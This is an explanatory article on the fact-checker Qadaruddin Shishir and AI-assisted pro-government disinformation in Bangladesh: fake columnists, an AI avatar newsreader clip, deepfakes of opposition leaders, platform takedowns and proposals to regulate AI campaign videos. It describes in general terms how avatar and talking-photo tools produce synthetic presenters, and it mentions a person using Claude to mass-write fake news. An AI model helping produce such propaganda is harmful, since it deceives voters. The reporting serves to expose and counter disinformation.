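# Qadaruddin Shishir and the AI news presenters in Bangladesh's pro-government propaganda

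## Who is Qadaruddin Shishir, and what was he investigating before the 2024 election?

Qadaruddin Shishir is a Bangladeshi journalist who has spent most of his career fact-checking claims online and in the press. In 2023, before a general election that the main opposition party boycotted, he was the fact-checking editor for Bangladesh at Agence France-Presse (AFP), the French news agency. That September, AFP's fact-checkers exposed hundreds of newspaper articles that praised the government under the names of scholars who seemed not to exist. By December, the Financial Times had reported that pro-government outlets and influencers were also using cheap artificial intelligence (AI) tools to make videos, including a news clip with a computer-generated presenter.

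### The election of January 2024

Sheikh Hasina's party, the Awami League, had governed Bangladesh since 2009. *Deep Fakes and Disinformation in Bangladesh* (2023), an analysis published in The Diplomat the month before the 2024 election, described the 2014 and 2018 elections as controversial and predicted that this one would also be flawed. The main opposition party, the Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP), was boycotting it. The BNP believed that no election under Hasina could be fair, and the opposition wanted a neutral caretaker government to oversee the vote, according to *Election Disinformation, Telegram Blackmailers, Water Lords*, a review of the year's reporting by the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN). The government had jailed very large numbers of BNP leaders and activists. It had also used the Digital Security Act to arrest hundreds of people, including teenagers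 and academics, for criticising it on social media. Bangladesh ranked 163rd in the 2023 World Press Freedom Index, 11 places below Taliban-ruled Afghanistan.

The United States was pressing the Bangladeshi government for a free vote. In December 2021 it had sanctioned officials of the Rapid Action Battalion, a special police force, for human rights abuses. According to The Diplomat, a wave of disinformation against the Biden administration began soon after. Much of the pro-government material described below is hostile to the United States.

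Hasina stayed in office for seven months after the vote on 7 January 2024, until mass protests brought down her government and she fled to India on 5 August. GIJN reported that a UN investigation put the death toll from the protests and violence of that July and August at 1,400 or more. An interim government under Muhammad Yunus, an economist and Nobel laureate, ran the country until the election of 12 February 2026, which brought the BNP to power.

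### From BD FactCheck to The Dissent

Shishir worked in television before he took up fact-checking. In early 2017 he and Zahed Arman set up BD FactCheck, a website for debunking false stories, as an experiment. Shishir told the Swedish media institute Fojo that they got the idea from the worldwide alarm about fake news around the 2016 American election (*Fact checking takes off in Bangladesh*, 2020). He said they were novices, and a year in they took a long training course that Fojo ran with MRDI, a media development organisation in Dhaka. The site became popular among students in 2018, when it checked rumours about two student movements, one against job quotas and one for safer roads.

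Shishir told Fojo that he had led BD FactCheck for two and a half years as a volunteer, and he was still a reporter at Jamuna Television in Dhaka until about 2019. His first paid fact-checking job was leading the team at BOOM Bangladesh. BOOM was a partner in Facebook's third-party fact-checking programme, in which the company pays outside organisations to review posts on its platform.

In 2021 Shishir published a *Fact Checking and Verification Handbook* in Bengali, according to *Qadaruddin Shishir*, a short biography from BJIM, an association of Bangladeshi journalists in international media. BJIM describes him as the pioneer of fact-checking in Bangladesh. He co-founded the association, so this is not quite an outside opinion, though The Diplomat used much the same word. He moved from BOOM to AFP's Dhaka bureau as Bengali-language editor of its fact-checking service.

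Alongside these jobs he wrote columns, several of them about failures in the mainstream press. *Qadaruddin Shishir*, The Daily Star's page of his work, lists a December 2022 column about at least ten false or misleading stories that fact-checkers had found in leading newspapers and on television. Eight of those stories were about the football World Cup. Another column, from three days after the 2024 election, examined the people who had come to observe it.

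He had left AFP by December 2024, when he began teaching a five-month course in digital investigation for MRDI. He has since started his own investigative outlet, The Dissent, which has published a report on Pakistan-linked accounts that pushed unconfirmed claims about a fighter-jet purchase. The Sentinel summarised that report in *Pak-linked networks using AI, coordinated amplification to influence Bangladesh’s digital discourse*. Al Jazeera's documentary series Witness made a film about Shishir, dated August 2026.

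### What fact-checkers look for

A fact-checker traces a circulating claim, picture or video to its source and publishes the finding with the evidence. MRDI's *Digital Investigation Fellowship* sets out the syllabus of Shishir's course session by session, which gives a fair idea of how this is done. Six young journalists learned to run reverse image searches, which find earlier copies of a photograph, and to read metadata, the hidden record of when and how someone made a file. They compared the backgrounds of pictures with maps and satellite images, and checked videos frame by frame for signs of AI. They also practised archiving, because people who post false material often delete it.

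One session dealt with disinformation networks. Investigating them differs from debunking a single post, which leaves its makers free to produce another. MRDI set up the fellowship because it thought fact-checking alone didn't address the causes of disinformation, and it wanted reporters who could trace false stories back to the people behind them. AFP had the staff to attempt both fact-checking and this kind of investigation. Its digital verification team has more than 100 journalists around the world, according to GIJN's *Lessons Learned from Investigating Misinformation Around the World*. An outside assessor found that the service met all the principles of the International Fact-Checking Network, the profession's standards body.

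Disinformation is false or misleading material that somebody spreads on purpose, while the same falsehood from a person who believes it is misinformation. A fact-checker can rarely observe intent directly and usually has to infer it from patterns such as repetition, coordination and faked identities.

A deepfake is video or audio, made or altered with AI, that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. Global Voices' *How artificial intelligence and synthetic reality shaped Bangladesh’s 2026 election* (2026) describes clear cases: videos in which Hasina, in exile, appeared to make statements she never made, and one in which Mahathir Mohamad, the former prime minister of Malaysia, appeared to endorse her as Bangladesh's legitimate leader. Press coverage often uses the word for any AI video of a person, and The Diplomat counted the AI presenter as a deepfake. Under the narrower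 definition, a synthetic newsreader is not a deepfake, because it does not imitate anyone the audience is supposed to recognise.

### The scholars with no records

Pro-government disinformation was already well established in Bangladesh. In December 2018, ten days before that year's election, Facebook removed nine pages and six accounts for "coordinated inauthentic behaviour", its term for organised efforts to sway public debate in which fake accounts are central. The pages imitated credible news outlets and attacked the opposition, and Facebook linked them to people associated with the government, according to The Diplomat.

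The articles AFP found in September 2023 were less crude, since they appeared in real newspapers. *Fake experts drive disinformation before Bangladesh polls*, the agency's report as reprinted in the Dhaka daily Prothom Alo, analyses more than 700 articles on at least 60 news sites in Bangladesh and abroad. The articles were published under 35 names, all of which had first appeared online in 2022. They overwhelmingly supported the government's line, and many were also staunchly pro-Beijing and fiercely critical of Washington. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, published such pieces, Foreign Policy magazine's South Asia newsletter quoted them, and some appeared on Bangladeshi government websites.

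The reporters first searched online for the 35 writers and found only their articles, with no visible social media profiles or papers in academic journals. An ordinary person might leave no such trace, but at least 17 of the writers claimed links to major universities, and it is hard to explain a working academic with no publications or staff page. AFP found no university records for the 17. Eight universities, including Toronto, Delaware, Lucerne and the National University of Singapore, confirmed that they had never heard of nine of the writers. Jawaharlal Nehru University in Delhi checked its rolls for one man and did not find him.

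Eight of the columnists' photographs showed other people, including a fashion influencer with a following on Indian social media. AFP did not explain how it traced them, though reverse image search is the usual way. The reporters also compared texts and found the same article under one name in English and another in Bengali. They checked quotations with the people quoted. Gerard McCarthy, who teaches at the International Institute of Social Studies in the Netherlands, told them that the remarks attributed to him in an article condemning Western "duplicity" towards Myanmar were entirely made up.

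The most prolific example AFP described was "Doreen Chowdhury", whose articles, at least 60 in all, praised the government and closer ties with China and described gun violence in the United States as a threat to human rights. Her photograph was of an Indian actor, and the University of Groningen, where she was supposedly a doctoral researcher, had no record of her. The Bangkok Post and a London School of Economics blog published "Fumiko Yamada", supposedly a specialist in Bangladesh Studies at the University of Melbourne. The university had no record of her and does not have Bangladesh Studies as a distinct field.

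AFP wrote that it could not prove whether the 35 names belonged to real people, but The Diplomat dropped this caution and wrote of "35 fake names". The evidence is strongest for the nine writers whom universities disowned and the eight with other people's faces (Chowdhury is in both groups), and weakest for those who left no trace. Somebody who answered the email address under Chowdhury's articles said the name was an alias "to avoid security concerns", but declined to give a real name or explain the photograph. Although pen names are common where critics go to prison, this writer was praising the government, and a need for safety does not explain an invented university post.

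### Who was behind the articles?

AFP attributed the campaign to unknown actors and said only that it appeared intended to benefit Hasina's government, but A Al Mamun, a journalism professor at the University of Rajshahi, called it a coordinated influence operation. The most suggestive evidence was the timing of a surge in articles, which began around September 2022, when the foreign ministry called for "good columnists" to counter negative propaganda.

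BenarNews' *Exposé about op-eds by dubious writers shocks Bangladeshi journalists* explains where that call came from. The ministry told a parliamentary committee that it planned a new branch to counter propaganda and run a positive campaign for the country, and asked the committee to recommend writers. The newspaper New Age reported this at the time, citing a committee member. BenarNews pointed out that AFP did not state that the request and the articles were linked.

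A.K. Abdul Momen, the foreign minister, had told AFP he did not have enough time to comment, but he told BenarNews that the government had never hired anyone to write in its favour and had no special wing or panel of writers. Muhammad Faruk Khan, the Awami League lawmaker who chaired the committee, also denied a link, but added that the committee had "not yet" sent the ministry its recommendations about columnists. His remark suggests the request was genuine, but it does not show that anyone acted on it, let alone that the ministry recruited these 35.

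Some Bangladeshi editors thought it was obvious who had created the articles. Matiur Rahman Chowdhury of the daily Manab Zamin told BenarNews that one could "easily deduce" that it was a group paid by the government. That may well be the most likely explanation, but it is inferred from who benefited, and the articles also praised Beijing, so the government in Dhaka was not the only beneficiary. Nobody produced a confession or evidence of a payment or instruction.

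Editors who ran the articles told AFP that they had looked at the writer's academic background and seen earlier pieces elsewhere, so each publication that accepted an article made the next one easier to place. "We trusted the credentials," said Mubin S Khan, features editor of the Business Standard in Dhaka. The Daily Star admitted in *Independent media's latest stink bomb* that it had been among those fooled, and the editor of the Dhaka Tribune said that his paper was confirming the names and taking their articles down. Writing back with questions would have caught some of the fake writers. When BenarNews editors did this after receiving unsolicited articles from self-described Bangladesh experts, nobody replied.

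It is unclear how much of the investigation was Shishir's own work. *Fake experts drive disinformation before Bangladesh polls*, as reprinted in Pakistan's Daily Times, credits only AFP, and The Diplomat credits the agency's fact-checking team in Bangladesh, where Shishir was editor. No published credit separates his work from his colleagues', so the investigation is best treated as the team's.

Fake writers, who had been used to support the government, kept appearing after it fell. In March 2025 the Bangladeshi research group Dismislab found ghost authors attacking the interim government in International Policy Digest, an American website. Asia News Network's *Ghost authors dish out questionable articles on Bangladesh* (2025) reported that Dismislab tested the site's checks by inventing a writer with an AI-generated portrait and submitting an article from ChatGPT under her name, which the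 site published. AFP had caught eight of the fake columnists from 2023 because their portraits were taken from strangers, but a reverse image search can't find an original for an AI-generated face.

The AI presenter of late 2023 was similar. The Diplomat compared the two because both attacked the United States, but both also made the criticism seem independent. When a Bangladeshi minister accuses Washington of interference, everyone knows which side the minister is on. A Melbourne academic or a newsreader who makes the same accusation seems to have no stake in the election.

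## What were the AI presenter videos, and how were they made and spread?

Nearly everything on record about the videos comes from Benjamin Parkin's *Deepfakes for $24 a month*, which the Financial Times published in mid-December 2023. It described three videos, one with an AI presenter and two that were deepfakes of opposition politicians. Dhaka Tribune's *Bangladesh grapples with deepfakes ahead of polls* (2023) and The Daily Star's *Pro-government outlets spreading AI generated misinformation, report finds* relayed his findings to Bangladeshi readers but added no new clips, so only one AI presenter clip from this campaign is on record.

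### The "World News" clip

An outlet called BD Politico posted the presenter clip on X in September 2023, the same month that AFP exposed the fake columnists. It looked like a studio segment on a channel called "World News". A male newsreader, shown between images of rioting, accused American diplomats of interfering in Bangladesh's elections and blamed them for political violence.

Parkin called BD Politico an online news outlet, and The Daily Star called it a page on X. Neither named an owner. Parkin presented the video as an example of pro-government disinformation but reported no evidence that the Awami League or the government had ordered it. He also did not say whether BD Politico made the video or only posted it. BD Politico did not respond to his request for comment.

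The newsreader also appears in promotional material for HeyGen, a Los Angeles company that sells AI video tools, as a stock avatar named "Edward". The match is strong evidence that somebody made the clip with HeyGen, but it doesn't help identify that person, because any HeyGen customer could use the avatar. HeyGen's customer records might have shown who did, but the company did not respond to Parkin either.

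### How an avatar service works

An AI avatar is a synthetic on-screen speaker that reads out whatever a customer types. Making one usually starts with filming a person. In *An AI startup made a hyperrealistic deepfake of me that’s so good*, Melissa Heikkilä (2024) described her session at Synthesia, a London company in the same business as HeyGen. She stood before a green screen and moved her head and then her eyes in circles so that the system could capture her colouring and features. She said "All the boys ate a fish", which takes the mouth through the movements needed for vowels and consonants. The crew filmed her standing in silence, then reading a script in neutral, encouraging, annoyed and excited tones. Afterwards she read more text aloud for voice samples, including a statement consenting to the cloning of her voice. Professional actors do much the same, usually in half a day, according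 to AFP's *They sold their likeness to AI platforms... and regretted it* (2025).

The company uses this material to train a model, a program that learns from examples how a face moves as it speaks. Synthesia made its early avatars with generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces images and a second is trained to tell them from real ones, so that the first gradually improves. Heikkilä found that by 2024 Synthesia had switched to diffusion models, which build up a picture by removing random noise in small steps. It also used large language models to help match the avatar's delivery to the script. HeyGen may have used different methods in 2023.

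Axios' *How to create your own personal deepfake* (2023) describes a reporter's trial of HeyGen at almost exactly the time of the BD Politico clip. Users could make a video without a camera by choosing one of the company's generic-faced avatars and a voice, then typing a script into a text box. The software turned the text into synthetic speech and generated a video in which the avatar's lips moved to match it. The reporter, using a personal avatar made from a two-minute video, produced a short segment in less than five minutes, though it took a couple of tries to get right. The avatar mispronounced the reporter's name until the script spelled it "Eena Freed", and in one version it didn't look at the camera.

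A studio background then makes the avatar look like a newsreader. Software can replace the green screen behind an actor with a newsroom. HeyGen's sales page *Create News Videos with AI* now advertises presenters combined with stock footage, tickers and on-screen graphics. Parkin did not say whether the "World News" studio came from a HeyGen template or somebody added it, along with the riot images, in an ordinary video editor.

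HeyGen had a content filter in 2023. Axios described it as blocking explicit or violent content, which would not include a newsreader calmly accusing diplomats of interference.

### The deepfakes of Rashed Iqbal Khan and Tarique Rahman

A talking photo needs much less material than an avatar because the software animates a single still picture of a face to match a soundtrack. One published photograph of a politician is enough, and the resulting video is a deepfake, unlike a clip with a stock avatar.

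Someone made a deepfake video of Rashed Iqbal Khan, the acting president of the BNP's student wing, by animating a photograph of him. Tamara Yesmin Toma examined the video for Dismislab in *Deepfake videos of politicians spreading on Facebook*. It still carried the logo of D-ID, a Tel Aviv company whose software animates still pictures. Toma traced the photograph to Khan's Facebook page, where it was posted on 21 February, and found that several news outlets had since reused it. The soundtrack included AI-generated audio.

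The video gave Khan's age as 47. Official records put his birth in 1987, according to a media report that Toma cited, so he was 36 at most in 2023. Khan said he finished higher secondary school in 2005, which fits a birth in 1987. Someone aged 47 in 2023 would have been nearly 30 by then. The Tech Global Institute, a think-tank, described the video to Parkin as an effort to discredit Khan. If so, the false age makes sense, because a student leader in his late forties is easy to mock.

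The video of Tarique Rahman, the BNP's acting chairman, who was living in exile in Britain, was potentially more damaging. It showed him suggesting that the party "keep quiet" about Gaza to avoid displeasing the United States. Parkin called this a potentially ruinous position in a Muslim-majority country with strong sympathy for the Palestinians. The portrayal of an opposition leader deferring to Washington also fitted well with the "World News" clip, which portrayed Washington as meddling on the opposition's side. However, Parkin reported nothing to connect the makers of the two videos.

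The Tech Global Institute and Witness, a media non-profit, both concluded that the Rahman video was likely AI-generated. Parkin did not explain how they reached this conclusion or name a tool, so there is less technical evidence for this video than for the other two, where a logo and a face from a catalogue point to particular companies. Sabhanaz Rashid Diya, the institute's founder and a former Meta executive, told him that reliable detection tools were lacking and that off-the-shelf products did especially badly with languages other than English. She was more worried that politicians would dismiss genuine recordings as AI fakes. A politician in India had already tried this with leaked audio, and fact-checkers rejected his claim.

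Fake videos also targeted other politicians. Toma found a Facebook video from 30 July that put the face of Nipun Roy Chowdhury, a member of the BNP's central committee, on an Indian actress in a scene from a web series. On election day, a fake video showed Abdullah Nahid Nigar, an independent candidate in the north of the country, withdrawing from the race. Dismislab found that the video was made with AI, according to Tohidul Islam Raso's *Fake News of Candidate withdrawing from election circulated on Facebook*. In The Business Standard's *BNP claims acting chairman's speech distorted by using AI*, Ruhul Kabir Rizvi, a senior BNP official, alleged that pro-government platforms were spreading a doctored version of a speech Rahman had given over Zoom, and that people were using it to extort money from the party's supporters. None of these accounts mentions an AI newsreader.

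### Wolf News and House of News

Similar videos had appeared before BD Politico's clip. In late 2022 the network analysis company Graphika noticed two videos from "Wolf News", an outlet that probably never existed. The accounts promoting them belonged to Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese influence operation that Graphika had been tracking since 2019. One video attacked the American government's record on gun violence, and the other stressed the importance of cooperation between China and the United States to the world economy.

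Graphika's *Deepfake It Till You Make It* describes how the analysts identified the presenters. They first assumed that the man and woman were paid actors, because an operation in Pakistan had once hired commercial script readers for fake news reports. A reverse image search then found the same two faces in unrelated marketing videos in several languages. The man introduced himself as an avatar in one of these videos, an advertisement for freight brokers. The analysts later found both faces on Synthesia's website, where customers could select them as "Jason" and "Anna". Parkin identified Edward through the same kind of match.

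The YouTube channel House of News appeared in Venezuela in February 2023. Its presenters spoke English with American accents and praised the state of the country under President Nicolás Maduro. In a clip described by The Star's *Venezuela, China, Biden and extraterrestrials*, one presenter asked, "How true is it that Venezuela is such a poor country?" Vice identified a presenter as Noah, another Synthesia avatar. The face belonged to Dan Dewhirst, a British actor who had sold his likeness to the company, according to International Business Times' *Actor Sells Likeness To AI Firm*.

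María Virginia Marín runs ProBox, a group that tracks misinformation in Venezuela. In The Irish Times' *Deep fake news videos ramp up misinformation in Venezuela* (2023), she said that an English-speaking reporter in what looks like international media can make viewers wonder whether the prosperity they don't see around them exists after all. A channel called "World News" might well seem credible for the same reason, although nobody has published research on how Bangladeshi viewers responded to it.

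Responsibility was about as hard to establish in Venezuela as in Bangladesh. Nisos' *Venezuelan Marketing Specialist Behind AI-Generated Journalists Linked to Known Disinformation Network* (2023) compared scripts, logos and locations and concluded that one marketing specialist had likely run the channel. His employer had held government contracts, but Nisos found no direct tie between the channel and the government, which denied any relationship. State television had nevertheless broadcast the clips.

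### How far the videos spread

Neither Parkin nor the newspapers that summarised his report gave view counts for any of the three Bangladeshi videos. Toma listed several Facebook posts and reels that carried the Khan and Chowdhury videos, so more than one copy circulated, but the list gives little indication of how many people watched. The "World News" clip could have reached a few hundred people or a great many, and the earlier cases don't narrow this down much. No Wolf News video that Graphika identified got more than 300 views, while House of News got hundreds of thousands on YouTube, though Nisos judged that the Venezuelan channel had not gained significant influence.

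Some evidence also suggests that AI video was a small part of the campaign in Bangladesh. Miraj Ahmed Chowdhury, who runs the media research firm Digitally Right, told Parkin that AI-generated disinformation was "still at an experimentation level" and that people were making most false material with conventional photo and video editors.

According to the published accounts, the presenter clip appeared on X and the deepfakes of politicians on Facebook. None of them documents a pro-government AI presenter on YouTube before the 2024 election, and Parkin's report mentions YouTube only in connection with the Venezuelan channels. Dismislab has since documented many deceptive videos on Bangladeshi YouTube, but most did not use synthetic people. In one week of March 2025, 29 channels posted doctored talk shows, mostly made by cutting up real interviews. Toma and her colleagues reviewed 288 of these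 videos and found an average of 12,000 views each, or roughly 3.5 million in total.

By the next election campaign, many had moved on to text-to-video, in which AI generates a whole scene, including the people, from a written description. Toma reported in *GenAI Storms Bangladesh's Pre-Election Campaigns* that in mid-2025 supporters of Jamaat-e-Islami, an Islamic party, and others were posting street interviews with invented voters, made with Google's video generator, Veo 3. Md. Touhidul Islam, also of Dismislab, wrote that the group had documented more than 800 AI-generated videos on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok in the first 15 days of January 2026. Fake newscasts in other countries have also moved to text-to-video. In *Fact check*, Ghaedi and Sidibe (2025) described Veo clips on TikTok that showed invented reporters, and some of the clips had gibberish in the captions. These scenes contain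 no stock avatars, so the method that exposed Edward and the Wolf News presenters would not work on them.

### What the companies did

Meta, which owns Facebook, removed the Rahman video after the Financial Times contacted it for comment. The BNP said it had been asking for such removals for some time, and AKM Wahiduzzaman, a party official, complained that "most of the time they don't bother to reply". Meta later removed a network linked to the Awami League in a separate action. D-ID said it was taking steps to block the user who had made the Khan video, because its terms forbid disinformation. X and HeyGen did not respond to Parkin. The Diplomat wrote shortly afterwards that the videos had been taken down or had become hard to find, but did not say who had removed each one.

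Synthesia had reacted more firmly to its own scandals earlier that year. It banned the customers behind Wolf News and House of News, and by March 2023 it had prohibited all news-style content, according to The Irish Times. It also introduced a digital watermark and a stricter review of each video. But Popular Science's *This fictitious news show is entirely produced by AI and deepfakes* reported that only four people monitored customers' videos for violations, and that they found propaganda harder to flag than hate speech or explicit material.

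The BD Politico clip appeared six months after Synthesia banned news-style videos, and it was made with a competitor's product. Nothing suggests that its maker had tried Synthesia first, but the ban could not have stopped anyone willing to use another service. HeyGen now markets synthetic newsreaders on a page titled *AI News Anchor for Broadcast-Quality Reporting*. In 2025 AFP found platforms with much looser rules than Synthesia's, and an AFP journalist got an avatar on one of them to say outrageous things.

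Google and Meta had announced that political campaigns would have to disclose digitally altered adverts. Diya expected this to achieve little in countries like Bangladesh, where adverts are a smaller part of political communication, and Parkin did not describe any of the three videos as an advert. Meta's transparency policy now also covers unpaid posts, but the AI campaign clips that Islam examined in January 2026 carried no label.

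## What has Shishir said about who spreads disinformation and how to regulate AI videos?

Between December 2023 and the end of 2025, Shishir commented on political disinformation in three news articles. In the first, he named the people he thought were mostly responsible. In the other two, published as another election approached, he wanted rules for AI videos. He doesn't mention the AI presenter clip or the cost of AI tools in any of these comments, and no other published remark by him on either subject has been found. Besides his column on election observers, The Daily Star's page of his work lists one article from the weeks after the 2024 election, which checked whether the BNP had launched an "India Out" campaign. Neither its title nor its summary mentions AI.

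### "Thousands of dollars" on Facebook

Shishir's first comment appeared in The Diplomat in December 2023, in an article about the AI videos that the Financial Times had just exposed. He was speaking about political disinformation in general. He said he had found in seven years of fact-checking that the government, the ruling party and their associates dominated it, and that they had "spent thousands of dollars" promoting it on Facebook. He added that groups affiliated with the opposition also spread disinformation.

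He did not say how he knew about the spending or what period he meant. The Diplomat's anonymous sources gave a similar account. They said government agencies, pro-government journalists and young technology entrepreneurs had teamed up and made disinformation a source of income. Mustafa Jabbar, a former telecommunications minister, had admitted on television that a group of young people working for the government could hack Facebook accounts and close them down.

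Meta provided firmer evidence five months later, when it again enforced its rule against coordinated inauthentic behaviour. The company judges accounts by how they behave rather than what they post, so a network of fake accounts can break the rule without posting anything false. The rule does not cover a politician who lies under his own name.

On 29 May 2024, Meta announced in its *Adversarial Threat Report* (Franklin, Hundley and colleagues, 2024) that it had removed 50 Facebook accounts and 98 pages run from Bangladesh for a Bangladeshi audience. This was a far bigger removal than the one before the 2018 election. Some pages posed as invented news outlets, others took the names of real ones, and a few used the BNP's name while attacking the BNP. The network posted mostly in Bengali, accusing the party of corruption and pre-election violence and praising the government. About 3.4 million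 accounts followed at least one of the pages. Although the network's operators had tried to hide their identities, Meta's investigators found links to individuals associated with the Awami League and its research wing, the Center for Research and Information (CRI).

So there was a large covert network with links to the ruling party, which fits Shishir's comment. Whether the ruling side dominated disinformation is harder to test, because Meta did not publish a comparison with everybody else's. Sumon Rahman, a journalism professor at the University of Liberal Arts Bangladesh, shared Shishir's view, saying in Prothom Alo's *Misleading information on Facebook, ‘affiliation’ with ruling party* that ruling parties everywhere are far ahead of the opposition in this kind of publicity. According to Global Voices' *Bangladesh* (2024), TikTok also removed 2,358 accounts that had promoted a party to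 Bengali-speaking voters, but did not disclose who was behind them.

### BD Politico on Meta's list

Franklin and colleagues named BD Politico, the outlet that posted the AI presenter clip, in their appendix but not in their description of the Bangladeshi network. The appendix lists accounts and websites that Meta associated with the network, so that other researchers could look into them. The list includes two BD Politico web domains, its X account and its YouTube channel.

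Meta's list is the strongest published link between the presenter clip and people around the Awami League. It places BD Politico in a network with ties to those people, but does not show that any of them commissioned the video or knew about it. When Parkin wrote about the clip, nobody had publicly identified who was behind the outlet. Meta did not mention the clip. Its investigators wrote that they had seen AI-generated newsreaders in influence operations, but the examples they cited were the pro-Chinese Spamouflage videos and propaganda for the Islamic State group.

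Meta could not remove anything from X, where BD Politico had posted the clip. In July 2024 Global Voices found that some of the accounts removed from Facebook were still active on X under the same names.

### The Awami League's reply and the $60

The Awami League rejected Meta's findings. According to Dhaka Tribune's *Facebook removes coordinated fake accounts linked to Awami League* (2024), the party's office secretary, Biplob Barua, called the report politically biased and complained that Meta had ignored accounts abroad that spread misinformation about Bangladesh and senior party leaders. Tonmoy Ahmed, who coordinates the party's web team and the CRI, cited hundreds of links to disinformation against the party that Facebook had left up. Meta's list included Ahmed's own X account.

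Mohammad Ali Arafat, the state minister for information, told Prothom Alo that Meta had not explained how the people behind the accounts were involved with the party. This is a fair criticism because Meta published the names of websites and accounts but not the evidence tying them to particular people, so outsiders have to trust its investigators. Arafat also objected that Meta had not specified which posts were untrue. This objection fails because Meta removed the network for using fake accounts. He blamed BNP and Jamaat activists for the report, but Prothom Alo recorded no evidence from him for this.

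The party's web team also made an argument about money. Meta had found only about $60 of Facebook advertising by the network, while BNP Media Cell, the BNP's official public relations page, had spent $9,751 in a year. The team asked whether "financial gains" explained Facebook's lack of objectivity, according to an article by the Dhaka news agency UNB that strongly favoured the party. But BNP Media Cell advertised in its own name, whereas Meta had accused the network of using fake accounts.

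The $60 does not disprove Shishir's claim that thousands were spent, because it covers only Facebook adverts bought by one network. He was talking about the government, the party and all their associates over an unstated period. Digitally Right, whose study produced the BNP figure, found that Facebook pages with political endorsements had spent about $65,142 on political adverts in a year. It also criticised Meta for failing to detect undeclared political adverts. Against that total, a few thousand dollars from the ruling side sounds quite plausible. But the spending claim still rests on Shishir's word, because UNB did not report how much of the money came from pro-government pages, and an advert is not disinformation just because a party paid for it.

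Advertising may also have been a small part of what the network cost. Meta listed 16 web domains, which probably cost more than $60 to register. The investigators also observed a regular shift pattern that looks a lot like a job. Posting ran from 1 p.m. to 3 a.m. Bangladesh time, peaked between 7 p.m. and midnight, and dropped noticeably on Fridays, the weekly day off. If anyone was paid wages, those would have far exceeded the advertising bill, but Meta published nothing about pay.

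The UNB article, though biased, contains an example of what Shishir may have meant about the opposition. In October 2023 a man named Mian Arefy sat among party leaders in the BNP's Dhaka office and introduced himself as an adviser to President Joe Biden. Supporters of the BNP and Jamaat circulated the video widely as evidence that Biden backed their cause.

### Should the law ban negative AI videos?

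Shishir next commented in 2025, after supporters of Jamaat and then of other parties began posting AI videos of invented voters. In Dhaka Tribune's *AI-generated videos stir political storm ahead of Bangladesh elections*, he urged the government or the Election Commission to introduce a legal framework before the vote. He said it should allow positive AI campaign videos that carried a disclaimer, and ban negative or "rivalry" campaigns and hate speech. He also said digital literacy in Bangladesh was around 10 percent, without giving a source.

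The newspaper wrote in the same article that free and low-cost tools such as HeyGen let anyone with a smartphone make convincing videos. Fahmidul Huq, who teaches at Bard College in the United States, said that deepfakes used to be expensive and slow to make. Huq wanted labels on AI videos and public commitments from the parties but, unlike Shishir, did not call for a ban on negative AI videos.

Shishir's proposal treats AI videos differently depending on whether they are positive or negative, but that doesn't determine whether they are accurate. The Daily Star (2026) analysed 97 AI-made posts from the month or so before late January 2026. In one video, an invented Hindu man said that this time Hindus would vote for Jamaat. The message is positive, but it gives a false impression of who supports the party. Shishir would let it circulate with a disclaimer. In another, a fruit seller accused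 the BNP of planning to steal votes, which Shishir would ban. His ban would apparently also cover an AI animation that correctly listed a minister's convictions for corruption, even if it carried a prominent label. Attacking an opponent's record is a normal part of an election campaign, and a party in power usually has the longest record to attack.

Someone would also have to decide what counted as negative, and Bangladesh's experience with laws of this kind is bad. Global Voices reported figures from the Centre for Governance Studies, a Bangladeshi think-tank, showing that 7,001 cases were filed under the Digital Security Act between October 2018 and September 2023 against 21,867 people, 451 of them journalists. Parliament passed the act in 2018 despite journalists' warnings that the authorities could use it against them. Amnesty International documented its growing use in 2023 against journalists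 who had reported critically on Awami League leaders. That September, the government replaced it with the Cyber Security Act, which civil society groups considered much the same law.

In his April 2023 Daily Star column, *Disinformation as a tool against journalists*, Shishir described the cases against the editor of Prothom Alo and one of his reporters over an article about food prices. A lawyer had accused the paper of publishing "false news", alleging that it had misidentified a child and attributed a quotation to him. As his title suggests, powerful people can use an accusation of disinformation to intimidate the press. In 2019 he had also written a column against laws that criminalise opinions the state dislikes. It is a little surprising, then, that the newspaper that reported his proposal mentioned no safeguard, such as a court or an independent body to rule on each video, though he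 may have suggested one that it did not print.

### Disinformation from inside and outside the country

His third comment, in late 2025, partly addresses this problem. It appeared in The Business Standard's *Is Bangladesh prepared for AI-generated info wars in upcoming elections?*, which opened with an AI video of an invented Rapid Action Battalion officer. The officer claimed that the BNP and Jamaat's student wing had planted bombs to blame the Awami League.

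Shishir, by then editor of The Dissent, said that no framework for AI content could rely solely on government directives, and he called for "a coordinated effort involving the government, journalists, technologists, and human rights advocates". He also distinguished the government's legal measures from the platforms' own actions, including how quickly they respond. Giving journalists and rights advocates a say would make it harder for a government to treat all criticism as negative campaigning. But he did not explain how such a group would reach decisions or who would enforce them, and the article did not record whether he still favoured the ban.

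He also distinguished internal disinformation, which comes from rival groups in the country whose efforts sometimes appear coordinated, from external disinformation, which comes from abroad. He thought the two could seriously affect the election if they reinforced each other. The newspaper's examples were factions of the Awami League and parts of the Indian media and social media.

One operation described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) doesn't fit this division neatly. A person in Gaibandha, a district in northern Bangladesh, used the company's AI model, Claude, to automate writing fake Bengali news for rural Awami League supporters. The operation was domestic, but it served a party that could not contest the election and whose leader was in exile. Some of the stories also suited Indian interests. Anthropic found no evidence that a state was directing the work,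 and no proof that the party had directed or funded it.

The Awami League was out of power by this time, so counts from 2025 and 2026 cannot confirm or refute what Shishir had said about it in 2023. The counts also don't agree very well with each other. BanglaFact, a fact-checking team at the state-run Press Institute of Bangladesh, studied AI content from July to September 2025 and found that 68 percent of the political material concerned the Awami League and mostly promoted it, according to Dhaka Tribune (2025). In The Daily Star's sample from a few months later, 50 of the 97 posts came from pages that supported Jamaat, 30 from pro-BNP pages and 17 from pro-Awami League pages, which drew less than 1 percent of the engagement. The difference may be partly due to method, since BanglaFact counted which party the content was about and The Daily Star counted which party the page supported. BanglaFact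 also answered to a government that had replaced the Awami League.

### The 2026 election code

The Election Commission adopted rules on AI for the February 2026 election. Islam and Abrar, in *Unlabeled AI-generated media floods election campaigns as platforms fail to enforce rules*, quote the two main provisions of the code of conduct for parties and candidates. Section 16(b) prohibits the use of AI "with dishonest intent" in any matter related to the election. Section 16(g) prohibits parties, candidates and people acting for a candidate, whether or not they use AI, from creating or sharing false, misleading, biased, hateful, obscene or defamatory content with the intent to mislead voters or damage someone's reputation.

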